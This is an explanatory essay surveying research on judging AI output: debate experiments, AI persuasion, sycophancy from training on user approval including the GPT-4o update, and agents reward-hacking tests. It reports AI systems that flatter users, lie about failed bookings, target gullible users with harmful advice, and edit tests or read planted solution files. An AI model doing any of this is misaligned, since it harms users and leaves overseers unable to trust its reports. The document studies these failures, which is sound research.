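When Michael and colleagues' human consultants argued for a wrong answer, they convinced the judge 40 per cent of the time. Judges were 74 per cent accurate overall, which implies that consultants arguing for the right answer convinced them about 88 per cent of the time, if right and wrong answers were assigned equally often. If more persuasive consultants raised these rates to 60 per cent for wrong answers and 95 per cent for right ones, they would win over more judges, but accuracy would fall to about 68 per cent. If they convinced every judge, accuracy would be 50 per cent.

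When Khan and colleagues selected consultants for persuasiveness, the consultants' arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones, so judges' accuracy fell. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers.

In a debate the two sides can't both win, so any persuasiveness they share cancels out. Khan and colleagues measured what remains with Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. If A is the number of points by which a model's rating is higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one, then

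P(judge picks the right answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

Accuracy is 64 per cent with an advantage of 100 points and 76 per cent with 200. Across 20 debaters built from four models, the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Selecting debaters only for winning the judge's approval made the judge more accurate, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about approval.

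The result depended on the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' prose. Without genuine quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct. The judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both, so the prose was helping the dishonest side.

Choosing among a few drafts is also mild optimisation compared with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Nobody had trained these debaters to lie, and their developers had trained them to be honest. Some dishonest strategies may beat a good opponent, but these models may not have been able to find them.

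### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy exaggerates one danger, because its model argues for the wrong answer half the time and ordinary assistants don't. A judge who always agrees with a model that is right 75 per cent of the time will also be right 75 per cent of the time. To do better on questions with two answers, the judge has to reject the model's wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones, because there are three times as many right answers to reject by mistake. The required ratio rises as the model improves, reaching 19 to 1 for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

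Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in this position. They gave 192 participants hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's longer answers after researching them online, including the wrong ones.

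Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outscored both the people and the model working separately. They concluded that participants had probably gained partly by supplying facts that the model lacked. People will have fewer such facts to add as models learn more. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly.

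### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a test of debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Among mainstream judges, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after a consultancy. Debate helped sceptics less, although it did reduce their overconfidence.

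In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but was almost unchanged after a consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

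The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The judges began below chance, so a debate that confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50 per cent. They finished less than 8 points above that, far short of the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with quotations from a text. Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes by weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

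With models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier studies with disappointing results. In one, short debates about QuALITY stories didn't help judges. In another, from 2024, judges who saw a debate often did no better than judges answering alone when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

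*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly explains when debate helps a model judge, based on tests with code and logic problems. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Three of the five pairings of models met both conditions. In the other two, debate made no difference, and judges checked far less once they were given a critique. A single independent critique brought most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

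*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together, instead of competing, to narrow their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify.

People who are unsure of a subject may have little protection against false claims. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure listeners equally well whether they argued for true or false claims. False claims did relatively worse only with people already confident of the truth. That group was small, because participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong.

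### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (an earlier version appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of models and skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control condition was a chat with a model about something unrelated to politics.

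| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching produced no statistically clear improvement.

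The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all conditions the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

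In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the policy conversations.

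Changing someone's opinion on a contested policy is different from getting them to accept wrong work. Whether the UK should adopt a policy has no agreed correct answer, and a person who moves 13 points towards it may have learned something true. Participants were also giving their own views, whereas a judge's job is to find mistakes. Someone assessing a program can run it and see whether it crashes, however well its author defends it.

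Participants in the study were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. If raters score answers by how informative they seem, a model could therefore earn reward by adding false details. This would be true even though persuasion fades, because training uses the rater's immediate verdict.

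### Research papers judged by people who know the answer

Experts on a question are harder to satisfy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

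The authors rejected both results, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal state. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults.

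These reviewers were not won over, but the agents' papers were visibly weak and offered little that might have misled them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better case. The agents tended to drop attractive claims in favour of negative findings, and they wrote so densely that both reviewers complained. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample.

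Other judges were more lenient. One AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts dismissed outright. Human peer review can be unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

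The original authors had spent months on the questions the agents were answering. Few judges have that advantage, and nobody has it when a system works on a question no one has studied.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can hand part of the judging to a program that fluent writing doesn't affect. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, and the checker tests whether every step follows from its rules. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for all ten contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step nobody has proved yet.

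In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI has said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those manuscripts need specialist readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing hundreds of manuscripts would take a great deal of experts' time.

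Even a complete Lean proof settles only that the formal statement is true, given the definitions and assumptions in the file. A person still has to decide whether the statement is the one they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises this by asking for primes p and q such that

n − p − q = 0

This would be correct with ordinary subtraction. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so any prime p larger than n works. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long that brings Goldbach's conjecture no closer to a solution.

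Lean's acceptance of a proof is also a proxy. If developers reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts and also let it write the theorem statements, it can earn the reward by proving something easier than they intended. A mathematician can prevent this by fixing the statement and definitions beforehand. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. OpenAI's ten proofs in August, for example, came with a 249-page manuscript. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that experts also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

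People can also make mistakes when they apply a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by combining a limit on how often a correctly applied check passes a false claim with a limit on how often the person misapplies it. If these limits are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim passes one check at most 40 per cent of the time, and passes all of five independent checks at most about 1 per cent of the time. Checks that miss the same errors are not independent, so five of them may be no better than one.

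### Judges whom nobody has tested

Judges have done well when they knew the subject thoroughly or could verify pieces of the evidence. Much of the work people want from AI systems meets neither condition. For example, a judge can't check a forecast of a new tax's effects by running it like a program or quoting a passage. Carro and colleagues' topics come closest to this situation, and debate left judges only a little better than chance on them.

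Researchers also have little evidence about advisers trained against their judge. In most of these experiments, they only told the models to be persuasive or picked their most persuasive drafts. Carro and colleagues describe two recent exceptions. Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematical problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking when they trained models through debate than with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment that trains a model against human experts on work they can't check.

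## Assistants trained on their users' approval

Most of the judges discussed so far were hired raters, participants in experiments, or models used in their place. A company can also train an assistant on its own users' reactions, for instance by rewarding any answer that gets a thumbs-up. These reactions cost nothing to collect, and the company has commercial reasons to want satisfied users.

A hired rater usually compares two answers to somebody else's question, following the developer's instructions about what makes an answer good. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is judging a single answer to their own question, without instructions. Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may want to hear that the sister was wrong. Users seldom check what they're told, often because they asked about something they didn't know, and they may click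 long before they find out whether the advice was good.

An assistant trained on user feedback can also learn different tricks for different people, because users differ and it may have information about them from earlier conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model normally has no information about the hired rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

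### How much people reward agreement

Concern about sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, predates training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and reported that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

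In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how common such preferences are in three collections of human judgements. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

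| Collection | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the website's visitors did. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the visitors favoured it far more than the crowdworkers did. The visitors' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points to 16.3, while the crowdworkers' shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. We would expect this if people are less critical of answers to their own questions. But the collections also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the contrast may have other causes.

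Much of the preference for agreement occurred in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, they did not train any models on the data, and training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a candid one 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the agreeing answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. If the KL penalty's β is 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58.

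### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when user feedback is its only reward. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations with simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.

After each round of conversations, the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated assistant held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

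They did this in four settings, using about 130,000 opening situations written by another model:

| Setting | What the assistant learned to do | Average rating before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking tickets or tables with a tool that always fails | Claim that the booking had succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
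| Advising on a risky action | Play down the risks so that the user would go ahead | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Discussing politics | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained assistant called it a great idea. In another, it congratulated a couple on a restaurant reservation that it had failed to make. The user couldn't see the tool's error message, so the assistant gained by hiding it, much as in Lang and colleagues' example of a failed software installation.

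The original model had been through safety training and behaved acceptably except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, as it did in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Some of this behaviour carried over between settings. For example, an assistant trained only to give advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating in that setting was 7.68.

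### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is implausible for personal problems, since many people who want to stop gambling would object to a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, with users who approved of sound advice. The assistant received a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

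Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with everyone else. The researchers showed it two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. It offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version to yell more often.

The average ratings show why targeting paid:

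| Training | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| With gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| With 2 per cent gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The first two rows can be treated as the assistant's choice between normal and harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 5.37/(4.31 + 5.37), or about 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue must be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. A profile describing a user as gullible can easily be that informative.

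In follow-up experiments, the researchers made the clues less obvious. The assistant still learned to target gameable users when the only difference in the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In the two hardest versions, users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, and the assistant had to learn about the users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

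However, half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable. At that share, by the same calculation, a clue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among gameable users for harmful behaviour to increase the average reward. The follow-ups therefore don't show that an assistant could use faint clues to identify gameable users when they make up only 2 per cent of the total. The forum version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of gameable examples may matter more than their share, which would make targeting easier for a company with millions of users.

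A company watching its average rating would have seen no sign of trouble. The figures in the table imply that the average rose from 6.74 to 7.13 when 2 per cent of users were gameable. Both groups were more satisfied than before.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it did improve scores on standard tests. For the assistant that discussed personal problems, a toxicity score fell from 0.12 before any of the training to 0.04, and a sycophancy score fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Someone relying on those tests would have thought the assistant safer than the original model.

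The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful replies, yet the assistant still learned to produce them. The researchers think it extrapolated from the remaining conversations, in which slightly worse advice earned slightly better ratings. If they are right, removing every harmful example isn't enough, and developers would also have to make sure that the ratings of acceptable answers didn't favor the worse ones.

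In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from inventing reservations, but the assistant began talking users out of booking instead. For example, when the tool failed to find tickets for *Swan Lake*, the assistant suggested that the ballet's slow pace might not suit everyone. GPT-4o-mini missed this tactic even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

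The researchers also asked trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Some wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses, but more often they stated no intention to deceive and argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to one user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended it anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

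All of this feedback came from language models whose instructions made them gameable. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice always enjoyed the result. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but they don't measure how many real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough, and that repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and perhaps unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues' human study as support, but they did so before the critique of its reading task appeared.

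### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully deployed for about three days before the rollback began, and some users had it for about five days.

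OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as though they were a normal part of training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a reward based on those data as new in the update. The update also changed the use of memory and included fresher data, among other changes.

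According to the second account, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

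Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much people use them. The small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

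Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Their impressions conflicted with the test results, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. User approval was both part of the reward and part of the evidence that the training had worked, so an A/B test judged by approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

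The two accounts establish that OpenAI trained a widely used assistant partly on its users' approval, that the resulting model was more sycophantic, and that users' early reactions helped it pass review. They don't show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, the obvious way to find out. It also didn't give the weights of the signals or measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes.

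This failure was also easier to notice than targeted manipulation would be, because everyone received the same flattering model. OpenAI's first account of it thanked the people who had spoken up. If only 2 per cent of users had received bad answers, and had been pleased with them, fewer people would have had reason to complain.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test results are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with advice that users soon regret, but not with mistakes they never discover.

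### Choosing models by vote

User approval can shape assistants without entering their training, as it did when OpenAI used an A/B test to decide what to release. Public leaderboards have a similar effect across companies. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A developer who enters ten versions of a model and releases the highest-ranked one is doing best-of-n sampling on models instead of answers.

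Part of the top-rated version's lead will be luck. If the ten versions are equally good and the random error in their ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. More votes reduce this error, but they don't remove the advantage of a version that has learned to agree with voters who are wrong.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a high position on this leaderboard for one of them, Maverick. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and differed from the model that Meta released. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and the released version later ranked much lower. Because Meta had customised its entry, this wasn't purely a case of selection without training. But such customisation can win votes even if the developer never trains on them.

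### Sycophancy in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with the user. They counted agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user's claim. Failure rates ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, with several of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom of the range. The newest models tested were from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generations, so the results don't cover the latest releases. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversations.

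The models gave in most often to people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. They failed on an average of 34.2 per cent of messages from such users and 14.0 per cent of messages from the most open-minded. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised every model's failure rate, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. These profiles were synthetic, and what a real assistant remembers about a user may be patchier or less relevant.

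Replacing human feedback with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to agree. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement anyway, and those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

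They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge that applied these criteria, and separately with criteria that favoured each value's opposite. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the judge favoured the value, at an average of 39.9 per cent compared with 36.9 per cent. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

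## Agents that game their tests when the task is hard

An AI agent can spend hours writing and running code, and few users could sensibly rate the result with a thumbs-up. Developers can instead run tests on the code or have another model grade it against a list of criteria. Nobody appears to have published a measure of how much training now relies on these automatic checks, but much of the 2026 research on reward hacking concerns agents graded this way.

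A test program applies the same standard every time it runs, but people choose what it measures and decide whether a high score means the work is good. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

If an agent passes a test by tampering with it, the test's author would take back the reward after seeing how the agent did it. That should make tampering easier to find than judge error, but people use tests largely to avoid examining the work themselves. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. The person deciding whether to trust the work may have little evidence except the score.

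METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found that the same models disavowed such strategies when asked about them. The models evidently had information about what their designers wanted, unlike the boat circling its lagoon.

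### Raising the price of an honest win

In the earlier example with 10 units of effort, the highest-scoring policy switched from real work to appearance when real work took too much effort. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by giving five language models puzzles of varying difficulty. The researchers had planted two ways to cheat in files the models could access: a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened the solution file or exploited the bug, so the count didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's behaviour.

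| Puzzle | What the researchers varied | Easiest of five levels | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. The planted bug let models ignore the size rule, so they could finish in 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven. Cheating saved 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest.

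For most combinations of model and puzzle, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played only ten games at each level of each puzzle, so a single rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any one figure. Game length could explain some of the rise in the Tower of Hanoi, because harder versions take longer and give a model more opportunities to look through the files. It can't explain a rise in Wordle, where harder versions allow fewer guesses.

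Roth and colleagues also varied how hard it was to cheat. In Wordle, the easiest version gave the solution file's location in the prompt, and the hardest encrypted the file and placed it among many decoys. Models used the file less as it became harder to find. Two of the five models used it every time the prompt gave its location and never otherwise. These results also fit the effort example.

The automatic count can include actions that aren't clearly cheating. The standard prompts told models to follow the rules of the game and mentioned the files, but didn't specify whether reading other files was allowed. A model that opened the solution file out of something like curiosity would be counted as hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate in every model tested, though not to zero. In longer sessions, models often played several games before their first hack and then nearly always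 hacked again, which is hard to explain as accidental.

### Shortcuts in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcuts in the data instead of in files or scoring code. They asked seven agents to write programs that predict a value from 50 other values in the same row of a table. The agents tried to improve a public test score, and the researchers then recomputed the score on hidden data without the shortcut. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined 1,258 runs and classed 57.1 per cent of their decisions as reward hacking.

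| Task | Available shortcut | Decisions that found hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Several rows come from each source, such as one user | Look up the source's other values | 82.5% |
| Test rows have near-copies in the training data | Copy the value from the matching row | 72.5% |
| Coin flips decide the labels, so there is nothing to learn | Keep whatever happens to fit the public test | 16.3% |

Hacking fell from 70.7 per cent of decisions on tables with 100 rows to 52.7 per cent with 10,000 and 47.9 per cent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues expect that larger tables make the honest pattern easier to learn. In the first two tasks, honest success was difficult on the smallest tables because the training rows came in groups of four near-copies, so an agent had only about 20 distinct examples to estimate 50 coefficients.

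But the size of the table also changes how much an agent can gain from a shortcut. On a coin-flip task with 20 test rows, a useless program's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so an agent can try a few dozen programs and keep one that scores 70 per cent by luck. With 20,000 test rows, the standard deviation is about a third of a point, so luck adds almost nothing to the score. Honest success was impossible at every size, so any decline in hacking on this task must have a cause other than honest success becoming easier. On the task with shared sources, hacking didn't fall as the tables grew. Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents took the shortcut there because it was still the easiest way to get a high score.

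The headline rate also depends on a broad definition of hacking, under which the judges were told to include ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on a flawed proxy. An agent told only to minimise its error could not have known that the hidden rows would come from new sources. The half of the runs in which the prompt ruled out shared sources, duplicates and similar shortcuts is more informative. The hacking rate in those runs was still 54.0 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent in the others. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate was 24.4 points lower.

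The two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, and a third AI judge from another company gave a similar overall rate. The comparison with people is weaker. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human verdicts, mostly on difficult cases, and each AI judge matched 19 of the 25 that were clear enough to use.

Their pilot experiments seem to contradict the prediction. The researchers asked agents to improve the training of a small language model, gave them unattainable targets, and told them that funding depended on strong results, but saw no clear cheating. Prasad and colleagues point out that the agents could keep making small legitimate changes indefinitely. The effort example depends on how much effort the next honest improvement takes, which can be little even when the target is out of reach.

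### Research that leaves little to check

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models one session on each of 38 research tasks. The prompts neither encouraged nor forbade hacking. An evaluator with the complete record of each session found 105 hacks, with support from automatic checks. Every model hacked at least three tasks.

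The tasks fell into two groups. Eighteen required a specific working product, such as a fast piece of compiled code, and models hacked these 2.9 per cent of the time. The other 20 covered more of the research process, including experiments and written claims that might leave little evidence in the code, and models hacked these 30.5 per cent of the time. In one task, which required a certificate of a model's performance, every agent that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself.

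Huang and colleagues grouped the tasks by what agents had to deliver, so this tenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of difficulty. Writing fast compiled code can be very hard, but a program can time it and check its output. The comparison suggests that loose checks matter a great deal, even if honest work takes the same effort.

In 51 sessions where the researchers could identify a first step towards gaming the evaluation, that step came a median of 71 per cent of the way through. The agents may have tried honest methods first and cheated when those failed. They may also have come across an opportunity late, since in 27 of the 51 sessions the researchers linked the first step to something the agent had just seen, such as exposed answers.

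More capable models didn't consistently hack more. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between general ability and the tendency to hack was 0.11, where zero means no relationship. It was −0.41 when ability was measured by a coding benchmark. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which could be true even if they don't hack more often.

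### Signs of failure inside the model

If difficulty causes hacking, a sign of this should appear within a run as honest attempts fail. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating. They then subtracted the model's average activity on stories where tasks went well from its average on stories where they went badly. The difference was a direction in the model's activity that they could measure during other work.

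They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, which nobody could pass honestly. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the "going badly" signal rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall strength of the model's activity over the ten turns before it first edited a test. In runs without cheating, the signal rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

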